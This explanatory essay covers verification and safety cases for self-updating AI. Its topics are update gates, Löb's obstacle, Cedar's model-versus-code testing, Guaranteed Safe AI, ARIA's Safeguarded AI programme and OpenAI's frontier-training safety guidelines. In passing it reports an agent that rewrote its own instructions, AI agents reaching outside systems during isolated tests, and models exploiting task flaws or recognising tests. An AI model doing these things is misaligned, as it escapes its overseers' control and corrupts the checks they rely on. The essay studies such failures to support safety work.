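The gate with the halving risk will probably never accept an update. Scrivens proves a more general version of this. Under a condition on how much the two distributions overlap, TPRₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β for constants C and β, with β below 1. If δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, some choice of β makes the sum of the TPRₙ finite.

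The theorem does not cover every schedule. Risks of 1/(n ln² n) fall more slowly but also have a finite sum. In the bell-curve example, a gate that follows this schedule meets both conditions, but it would make slow progress. Scrivens calculates that with Δ = 1 and a total risk of 1 over a million proposals, a statistical gate can accept at most about 87 safe updates. A proof-based gate that accepts half of the safe proposals would accept 500,000.

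Scrivens's proof-based gate starts from a version that engineers have verified. It accepts a new version only if that version's parameters lie within a distance r = m/L of the verified ones, where m is the safety margin and L is an upper bound on how fast the behaviour changes with the parameters. If a robot keeps 0.3 m from every obstacle and L is 15 m per unit of parameter change, r is 0.02. No version within this distance can hit an obstacle in the verified scenarios, so δ is 0.

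Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification rather than classification, but the assumptions do not support such a general rule. The ball test is itself a classifier with one feature, the distance from the verified version. The theorem does not rule it out because no unsafe version lies within r, so safe and unsafe proposals do not overlap at those distances. The important difference is the information the gate uses, since a proof shows where to set the threshold without learning it from examples.

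The result also depends heavily on Δ. With Δ = 5, the best statistical gate could accept about 600,000 safe updates out of a million, more than the proof-based gate. Scrivens reports measured values of Δ between 0.059 and 0.091 for three physical systems, and at those values the best statistical gate would accept fewer than two.

The system could also accept small updates for ever without getting better, because the ball stays centred on the original version. By Scrivens's bounds for four transformer designs, about 2 to 12 training steps fit inside the ball, and the figure is 2.3 for a design the size of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After those steps, someone has to verify a new centre.

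The test on GPT-2 is weaker than a proof. It counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 sampled versions inside the ball passed, and so did 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and applied a safety factor of five. The formula then gives a radius of about 97, but the test capped it at 2.53. If any of the eight failures lay within 97 of the original, the estimate of L was too low.

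### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask for a gate that always finishes, rejects every non-improvement and accepts every improvement. Their simplest score gives a program 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a current program with score 0. An attacker proposes a program q that runs the gate on the update from p to q and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

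- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own text in this way. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is close to Rice's theorem, but they extend it to designs that might seem to escape it. No procedure can always find an improvement among a generator's proposals without ever returning a non-improvement, even if it can read the generator's code. A gate that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, because a deterministic program could simulate every sequence of tosses and take the majority answer. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to build, but q still exists. Their theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

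As with containing a superintelligence, an imperfect gate on a system's changes to itself can still be safe if it accepts only updates that come with a valid proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, for example, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change raises its expected score. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements, which limits the system's progress more than its safety.

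A perfect gate becomes possible again with limits on how many steps each candidate may run, how many candidates there are and how long the generator may take to produce each one. The gate can then try them all. The program q no longer works, because running the gate takes longer than q's own time limit. But the gate now measures only what happens within that limit, and Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong over several updates. Here is their construction with ten tasks:

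| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the program faster at one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. The gate accepts all five updates because the measured score rises each time. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would expose the loss. A safety test with a fixed number of steps can likewise miss violations that occur later, whereas an inductive invariant covers runs of any length.

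### Certifying an equally strong successor

The induction over versions requires each gate to prove that the next gate is sound. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this if both gates rely on the same proof system, S. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, if S proves "if S proves X, then X", then S proves X.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency. Suppose S proves "if S proves X, then X". Adding "not X" to S as an axiom gives a larger system, which proves that S does not prove X. The larger system thereby proves its own consistency, since a contradiction in it would give a proof of X in S. By Gödel's result, the larger system is therefore inconsistent, so S proves X.

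Let X be "update u is safe". To certify a successor that accepts any update S proves safe, the current version must show, for every u, that if S proves u safe, then u is safe. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove every update safe, including dangerous ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this problem for a chain of agents that must each justify building the next, and calls it the Löbian obstacle.

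A stronger system can certify a weaker one, but each system in a chain built this way is weaker than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two ways to construct an endless chain in which no agent falls below a set strength. It also mentions restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the rules of reasoning, and presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the contradiction.

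*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It proves that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One result assumes that the agent's separate decisions already fit together well, an assumption the paper calls "bold and unjustifiable". An agent that never prefers to modify itself also isn't necessarily safe, since a harmful agent could be just as stable.

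Real gates also limit proof length. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of X can be than the proof of "if S proves X, then X".

For most engineering projects, the simplest solution is to prevent updates from changing the gate. A comment on the forum post *Seeking collaborators* suggests a similar "fixed meta level" for very capable AI. People decide once to trust S and its checker. Each update then needs only its own proof and must leave the gate unchanged. The system never has to prove that S is sound.

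### Constraint and novelty

Fixing the gate and the rules also limits what a system can become. Sheth and colleagues' paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is about systems that keep producing things an observer finds new but can learn to predict. This is a narrower meaning of "open-ended" than having no fixed bound on inputs, running time, size or design.

Sheth and colleagues argue that a safety certificate for an open-ended system can become invalid, because a later, more novel output may exceed a risk limit that today's outputs meet. They want researchers to address these risks before large-scale deployment, and they call for continuous evaluation, human and automated oversight, and mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems. Critics object that constraints may be ineffective or delay useful discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want to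 study the risks early, not restrict development broadly.

They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third, but they illustrate this rather than prove it. The claim is plausible when safety depends on people reviewing each output. For example, FunSearch, a program that searches for algorithms, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing bins, too many for people to review one by one. But a filter on database writes keeps H false however original the agent's code is, and it doesn't slow the agent's thinking. The conflict appears when the agent needs an action the filter doesn't cover, or when the output itself is dangerous, such as a recipe for a biological weapon.

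One proposal is to keep exploration close to known safe behaviour, and another is to limit how much successive outputs may differ. A limit on each step is not enough, because 100 steps of 0.1 can add up to a distance of 10. The limit has to apply to the distance from the last verified version.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that a fixed evaluator cannot fully judge a concept that a system invents later, because some of the concept's value appears only in tasks it makes possible. The paper proposes evaluators that evolve with the system. This may be reasonable for judging which ideas are useful. But if the same evaluator also decides what is safe, each change to it changes the gate, and the induction over versions needs a new proof.

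### Designs that survive updates

A fixed interface reduces how often the system needs a new proof. The designer freezes the list of actions, the filter, the facts it records and the update gate, and lets the language model, its prompt and its notes change freely. The proof for the file-permission agent holds whatever action the model chooses, so these changes do not affect it.

Changes to the frozen parts can arrive as proof-carrying updates. The supplier, which may be the agent itself, sends the new code with an invariant and a proof, and a small checker outside the agent verifies them. Suppose an update with the invariant "H is false" adds "restore", which changes production. The checker finds that "restore" makes H true when C is false, and rejects the update. The checker accepts a version that allows "restore" only when C is true. As with any machine-checked proof, the definition of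 H must come from an approved copy.

The designer should also decide in advance which changes require new checks:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New language model behind the same interface | Only measurements specific to the old model |
| New or changed action, or new filter code | The step obligation for everything affected, and the check on the switch |
| New behaviour by people or outside services | The safety game |
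| New meaning for a fact | Human review of the specification, then the proof |
| A set number of accepted updates | Tests with a longer time limit |

Rolling back to an earlier version limits the damage from a bad update, but it is also an update, so it has to meet the condition on the switch. If the restricted "grant" was version 1 and the filter was version 2, going back while W is true and C is false lets the next write make H true. The operator has to restore a matching state along with the code, and even that cannot undo an email already sent or a payment already made. The saved versions also have to go back far enough to include one from before the bad update. For the OpenClaw agent that rewrote its own instructions, a week of saved versions would have contained only altered ones.

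## Checking that the model matches the running system

An update can make a system differ from the model used in its proof. The two can also differ from the start if the engineers misunderstood the code, the hardware or the users. The proof can't reveal this mismatch because it covers only the model, so someone has to compare the model with the system itself.

The checks test whether the system does anything its model rules out, since a model that allows too much causes only false alarms.

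### Where a model and a system differ

| Source of mismatch | Example with the file-permission agent | How it shows | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A memory fault changes the stored value of C to true | C changes although nobody has confirmed | Error-correcting memory, or a second copy of the record |
| Configuration | An old password still gives access to production without the filter | Production changes with no matching entry in the filter's log | An audit of every account that can write |
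| Timing | A confirmation expires between the check and the write | Timestamps put the write after the expiry | Tests with added delays, and a monitor on response times |
| Missing action | The database also accepts "restore" | The log contains a command that the model lacks | A comparison of the database's commands with the model's actions |
| Environment | People withdraw confirmations by phone | The record still has C as true | Spot checks with the people concerned |

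Conformance testing gives the system and the model the same inputs and reports any step the system takes that the model does not allow. The file-permission filter has eight combinations of facts and four actions, so 32 tests cover every case in the model. These tests would miss a filter that stops checking C after its thousandth request, because that filter keeps state that the model does not include. Long random sequences of requests are more likely to expose it.

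Engineers can make the same comparison during real use by replaying the system's log through the model. If C changes from true to false between two actions and the model has no "expire" move, the replay fails at that point. Replay cannot detect that somebody withdrew a confirmation by phone, because C is still true in both the log and the model. Only a check outside the software, such as phoning a sample of the people who confirmed, would find the withdrawal.

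An auditor can check the configuration by comparing the running program's hash with the verified program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the code changes. The hash does not cover accounts that bypass the program, so the auditor has to list those separately. Customers of an online service cannot inspect the machine that runs it. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's plan for a British research programme, lists as an open challenge how to convince outsiders that a proof is about the system they are using. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories reached outside systems during tests that should have been isolated, which shows that isolation is also an assumption to verify.

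Hardware can fail even when the right program is running. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. On some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row. Proofs like seL4's assume that the hardware works as modelled, so they do not cover such attacks.

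Ordinary use reveals some false assumptions. If the braking car's computer takes 0.7 seconds to respond instead of the assumed 0.5, the car needs 54 m rather than 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor on response times would detect the delay long before an emergency.

Other assumptions fail only during an emergency. Suppose a car follows another at 20 m/s with a gap of 25 m, which is enough if the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², the required gap is 30 m. A monitor can detect the violation only once the braking has begun, and the car behind then hits the car ahead at about 7 m/s (25 km/h), even if it responds as planned. The designer therefore needs to include a margin in the assumed braking limit as well as monitor it.

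### Cedar: comparing a verified model with production code

Cedar is AWS's language for writing access policies. Developers write permissions as Cedar policies instead of embedding them in an application's code, and Cedar's engine makes each access decision for the application (Wells, *Cedar*, 2024). The engine combines "permit" and "forbid" policies the way "allow" and "deny" statements are combined in the policies that Zelkova checks.

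*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote Cedar's engine twice, first as a short model in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and again as production code in Rust. They proved several properties of the model, including that a matching "forbid" policy always takes precedence and that the order of the policies never affects the decision. The model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714. The production code has 15,693, including a parser that the team did not model.

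The team uses differential random testing to check that the Rust code matches the model. A program generates policies, data and requests, gives them to both the code and the model, and reports any difference in the answers. The tests run for six hours a day on each property, which for most properties means millions of inputs. The team did not prove that the two match, because tools for verifying Rust could not yet handle much of its standard library. They also decided against running code generated from Lean, because it would have been hard to debug.

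Purely random inputs would leave most of the code untested, because a random policy usually refers to users and files that do not exist, and both versions reject it. The generator therefore first creates a description of the data, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that use that data. Even so, 35.5 per cent of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". Another generator reduced this to 9.7 per cent.

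| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of the model | 4 | The validator, which checks policies for errors before use, never finished on some inputs |
| Comparing the model with the code | 10 | The two measured the length of a text differently |
| Testing properties of the code alone | 11 | The parser misread some patterns |

When the model and the Rust code disagree, either may be wrong. In one case the model wrongly rejected "::", a standard abbreviation in internet addresses. In another, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in addresses and the model did not. In octal, 010 means 8 rather than 10, so two programs can read the same text as different addresses, which is dangerous in a rule about who may connect. The disagreement about length came from an unclear specification. "José" has four characters but takes up five bytes in the most common encoding, so whether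 it fits a limit of four depends on which are counted. The team dropped the feature before release.

Testing also missed at least nine bugs. Three needed inputs that the generators did not produce or were very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed policies or data descriptions, and three were in functions that the tests did not call. One of the nine was the bug that kept the validator from finishing, which the team found only because Lean required a proof that the validator always finishes.

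More random testing raises the chance of finding an input on which the model and the code disagree, but only if the test generator can produce that input. Suppose the model and the code disagree on one input in a billion. Ten million random inputs have a 1 per cent chance of including such an input, and running that many every day for a year raises the chance to 97 per cent.

The parser is a separate risk, because an engine that correctly enforces a misread policy still gives the wrong answer. The team tested the parser by printing each policy as text, parsing that text and comparing the result with the original policy. This test found six of the bugs. AWS has a proof about the model and strong evidence that the code matches it, but the code could still allow a request that the model denies.

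### Guaranteed Safe AI

Cedar's developers can run their program millions of times to compare it with the model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proofs about AI systems that act on the outside world, where such a comparison is much harder. They define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
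- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, using an over-approximation where feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

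| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 0: none; 1: human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties; 5: rules written by AI and audited by people | 7: everything that people might want in every situation |
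| Verifier (0 to 10) | 0: none; 1: improvised tests | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. Cedar's proofs would be at about level 9, and the comparison between its model and its code at about level 4 or 5. The levels do not measure feasibility, so a hand-written rule at level 3 may be more useful than a level 7 specification that nobody knows how to write.

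Errors in the world model limit the guarantee however good the proof is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model then meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001, this is 90 per cent for 1,000 steps and 37 per cent for 10,000. The value of ε has to come from observation, because the proof contains no information about it.

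Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, they say a model can include its own uncertainty. This is right, but such a model may then be too uncertain to prove anything useful. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a proof has to cover every plan. Third, they say that every safety strategy depends on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since people can check explicit assumptions, but it does not make them true.

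### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Critics correctly object that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about a physical machine covers only an approximation of it. This limit applies to the braking car as much as to advanced AI.

They also cite the lack of precedents. No manufacturer offers a proof that a drone cannot crash or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make smallpox, though such a proof would be very valuable. NASA's engineers verified parts of the Perseverance rover's landing software, but nobody proved that it would land safely on Mars. The lack of such proofs is good evidence against promises of unconditional safety, but conditional proofs about physical behaviour do exist. In 2015, researchers published proofs about ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. These proofs assume that aircraft follow the system's advice.

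Another objection is that the most serious threats involve people and other living things, which nobody can model in enough detail. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful might require simulating the human body over years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Supporters reply that a proof does not always need a simulation. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on a spring can ever swing, and nobody has to calculate its path to know this. But nobody has found a comparable law for viruses in human bodies.

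A better reply is to prove something narrower. A synthesiser could reject any DNA sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority, instead of having to identify harmful sequences. The proof then concerns a signature check and tamper-resistant hardware, which engineers know how to model. As with the filter on database writes, people still decide what to approve, and the proof does not show that they decide correctly.

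Supporters also compare the approach to bridge building, where engineers follow rules with known limits and software could check that a design obeys them. Critics answer that the rules rely on the designer wanting the bridge to stand, and that a hostile designer could obey them all and still design one that collapses. This matters if the designs come from an untrusted AI, which might search for cases the rules don't cover.

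Claude Opus 4.5 completed 87 per cent of the Rust proofs described earlier. Some critics expected AI to give major help with these problems only once it was superintelligent, which already looks too pessimistic for writing proofs. But better proof-writing does not by itself improve our measurements of the world.

### The dispute about provably safe cars

One supporter gave self-driving cars as a practical example, citing Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye. The supporter first claimed that if all cars obeyed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic pointed to slippery roads, misread road layouts and pedestrians who do not follow the rules. The supporter then changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents" and added assumptions about pedestrians.

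That correction narrows the specification to forbid only collisions for which the car is responsible. This may be the right standard for a court, but the other collisions remain in the reachable set. Ruling them out as well could force the car to drive very slowly. A car with a half-second delay and brakes that slow it by 5 m/s² can travel at only about 13 km/h if it must be able to stop for someone who steps out 3 m ahead.

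Another critic doubted that a verified filter could keep a car safe without making it useless. SanDRA's results suggest that such a filter can do this on a simulated motorway, but city streets with pedestrians are harder.

Another useful suggestion from the exchange was to call such results "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measure progress by how far the assumptions shrink. That should be judged by how much the assumptions cover rather than by their number, since a single assumption, such as "the world model is correct", can cover a great deal.

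### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

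The programme had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He expected general models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the money to open-source software that people and AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs together.

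Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. Her reasons are that AI is making attacks easier and that an earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified software could withstand expert attackers. Dalrymple had also argued that results come faster in information technology and proposed a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration.

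ARIA's tooling plans still include physical systems. But its new focus avoids much of the dispute about modelling the world, because engineers can test a firewall against its model on millions of inputs, as AWS tests Cedar.

ARIA had allocated all the tooling money by May 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building secure products and £2 million to £3 million to a "red team" that would attack those products with AI tools. The first deadline was 1 July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect lists the next deadline for product teams as 31 October, so it is too early to judge the results.

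ARIA's earlier calls funded work on other subjects. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. HASH's own account, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Vilkinsons, 2026), adds that the company leads the programme's research on how people and AI work together on such models.

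The red team in the cybersecurity call could be a stronger check on the models than the developers' own tests, because its members have a reason to look for actions and inputs that the developers left out.

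## Building the safety case

A proof covers the model. Conformance tests and log replay compare the model with the system, and the owners' review covers the specification. Someone still has to decide whether these results together justify using the system. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

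### The parts and the two notations

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the filter checks C before every write". Evidence is a record of an observation or analysis, such as a test report or a machine-checked proof. An argument explains why evidence or smaller claims are enough to establish a larger claim. The context defines what the claims are about, including the version of the system and the conditions of use. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proof.

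Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation has symbols for claims, arguments and evidence. The equivalent symbols in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) are goals, strategies and solutions, and GSN has separate symbols for context and assumptions.

In many safety cases, the smaller claims make the larger one likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Suppose engineers list three accounts that can write to production and show that each one goes through the filter. To conclude that every write goes through the filter, they also need a side claim, with its own evidence, that no other account can write to production. Until they have that evidence, they can keep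 the side claim in the diagram and mark it as unsupported.

### A case for the file-permission example

The top claim could be "While the agent manages the customer database under current staff procedures, it never changes production without a human's confirmation." The "while" clause gives the context. The claim is about the design with the run-time filter, where confirmations can expire and the check and the write happen in one step.

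| Branch | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The model cannot reach a state in which H is true | An invariant and a machine-checked proof |
| Specification | If H is false, no change has happened without a human's agreement | Hazard analysis, deliberate mutation and the owners' review |
| Model | The model allows everything that people and the database can do | Log replay, a comparison of commands and spot checks |
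| Trusted base | The filter, its records and the hardware work as modelled | Conformance tests, hashes and an audit of accounts |
| Operation | Staff keep these conditions true after launch | Access logs, alarm drills and records of changes |

The model, trusted-base and operation branches establish that the running system does nothing the model rules out. The theorem then shows that H stays false in the running system, and the specification branch shows that keeping H false is what the owners wanted. If any of these claims is false, the top claim has no support, even though the proof is correct.

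### How much the evidence weighs

Evidence is useful only if it would be less likely were the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim for thinking about this:

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if c is false.

Let c be "the filter blocks every unconfirmed write" and e be "the filter passes all 32 conformance tests". A correct filter always passes, so P(e | c) is 1. If engineers think half of all faulty filters would also pass, the weight is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Adding long random test sequences that only 5 per cent of faulty filters would pass raises the weight to 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. The 32 tests have a weight of 0 against the filter that stops checking C after its thousandth request, because that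 filter also passes them all.

Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to numbers here. Asking how a faulty system could have produced the same evidence is useful even if nobody calculates the answer.

### Recording reasons the argument might fail

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. Rebutting defeaters are reasons why a claim may be false, undermining defeaters are reasons to doubt the evidence, and undercutting defeaters are reasons to doubt the step from premises to conclusion.

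Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, Assurance 2.0, makes defeaters (objections to the safety case) and the responses to them part of the case itself. Engineers can show that an objection is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt.

| Defeater | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model might ignore its instructions | Rebutting | The objection fails, because the proof lets the model choose any action |
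| An old password lets a script write without the filter | Rebutting | Engineers delete the password |
| The 32 tests miss faults that depend on earlier requests | Undermining | Engineers add long random sequences |
| The audit of accounts leaves out temporary access tokens | Undercutting | Engineers add tokens and a side claim that the list is complete |
| People sometimes withdraw a confirmation by phone | Rebutting | The owners accept the risk that remains after a change in procedure |

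Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it in the tree count as unsupported. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each defeater's rationale, assumptions and severity. The rationale matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer may know that the reason for dismissing it no longer applies.

Assurance 2.0 requires engineers to keep looking for doubts until no credible one remains that would change the conclusion, but they can never be sure they have found them all. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. It needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

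### How doubts add up

Suppose the proof is perfect, but the engineers have a 1 per cent doubt that the hardware works as modelled, a 2 per cent doubt that every write goes through the filter, and a 5 per cent doubt that the model includes everything people can do. The top claim holds if all three assumptions are true, so

doubt in the top claim ≤ 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08

This is the union bound again. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one assumption is false is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 7.8 per cent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) say in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that independence makes the sum of the doubts exact, but the sum is exact only if no two assumptions can be false at once.

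An 8 per cent doubt is not an 8 per cent failure rate. If some writes can bypass the filter, the agent might make one on every run or never. Let q be the probability of an unconfirmed change in a run, given that at least one assumption is false. Then

P(unconfirmed change in a run) ≤ 0.08 × q

A claim of at most one failure in a million runs would require q to be at most 1 in 80,000. The proof does not bound q, because it covers only the case in which every assumption is true. Without other evidence, q could be 1, so the safety case cannot support a bound below 8 per cent. Reducing the total doubt to one in a million would also support the claim, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify so little doubt about what people might do.

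Barrett and colleagues found the same difficulty in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. That part of the case had only seven components, but 95 per cent confidence in the claim required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each. With illustrative confidences of 60, 90 and 80 per cent in three components and certainty in the rest, adding up the doubts gives a lower bound of only 30 per cent confidence in the claim. Assuming the components are independent raises the figure to 43 per cent.

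A second argument for the same claim can help if it can succeed when the first fails. If two independent arguments each have an 8 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.64 per cent. But if both rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that both fail is still about 5.1 per cent, even if their other sources of doubt are independent.

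### Whether to assign numbers at all

Nobody can measure the 5 per cent doubt about the model the way an engineer measures a part's failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety cases. Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from every method by changing the proposers' own examples. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

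Engineers can express confidence in a safety case without probabilities by counting defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 7|8 means that engineers have resolved seven of the eight defeaters they identified. The count doesn't reflect severity, so the unresolved defeater could be a spelling mistake in a report or a password that bypasses the filter.

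Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates more reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models make the same mistakes. They found that confidence was difficult to estimate but that trying to do so improved the safety case, for instance by showing which doubts mattered most.

Rough probability estimates are more useful for rejecting a safety claim than for accepting one. If an engineer has a few per cent of doubt about one of a proof's assumptions, the proof cannot support a claim of one failure in a million, whether the true figure for the doubt is 2 or 10 per cent. Accepting such a claim would require more precise estimates than these.

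### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot pipe. The design had contained this danger for decades, and the safety case that BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence produced for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 should have identified it.

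Haddon-Cave concluded that most of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise to support that assumption. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because an aircraft with a rare but fatal flaw could easily have had a similar record.

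Independent challenge is the main remedy, but the Nimrod project already had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed BAE Systems' work without reading the reports. A challenger needs time and access to examine the evidence, and a duty to look for faults. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of challenge, first by the team, then by experts elsewhere in the organisation, and finally by outsiders, with corrections after each round. They cite an outside review of a missile-defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

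A safety case also needs triggers for review, because its evidence can become out of date. Besides the updates that require a new proof, these could include a new account with write access, a log entry that is inconsistent with the model, and a fixed date. After a trigger, the affected claims should be treated as unsupported until someone has checked them. If the top claim loses its support, the agent should lose write permission until that claim is supported again.

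### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that their developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do so.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but calls that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard.

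The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning and not deployment. Their main requests are:

| Area | What OpenAI asks for |
|---|---|
| Training | Reviews of the training data, and penalties for models that exploit flaws in their tasks |
| Alignment tests | Stress tests, and limits on how far a model may recognise that it is being tested |
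| Containment | Attempts to break out of the isolated training environment, using versions of the model in training |
| Monitoring | Live monitoring, tamper-proof records and an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time |
| Decisions | Written dissent, and a review by several senior leaders who can each veto the run |

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says the leaders responsible for a run should also be accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but they still work for the company that wants the run to continue.

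The evidence consists mainly of reviews, test results, attempted break-outs and monitoring records. Neither the press accounts nor thezvi's outline of the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* mentions formal proof. Formal proof could still support the containment claim. A solver could check whether the network rules permit any connection to an outside address, much as Zelkova checks storage policies. Other evidence would have to show that all traffic obeys those rules. thezvi considers the guidelines a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

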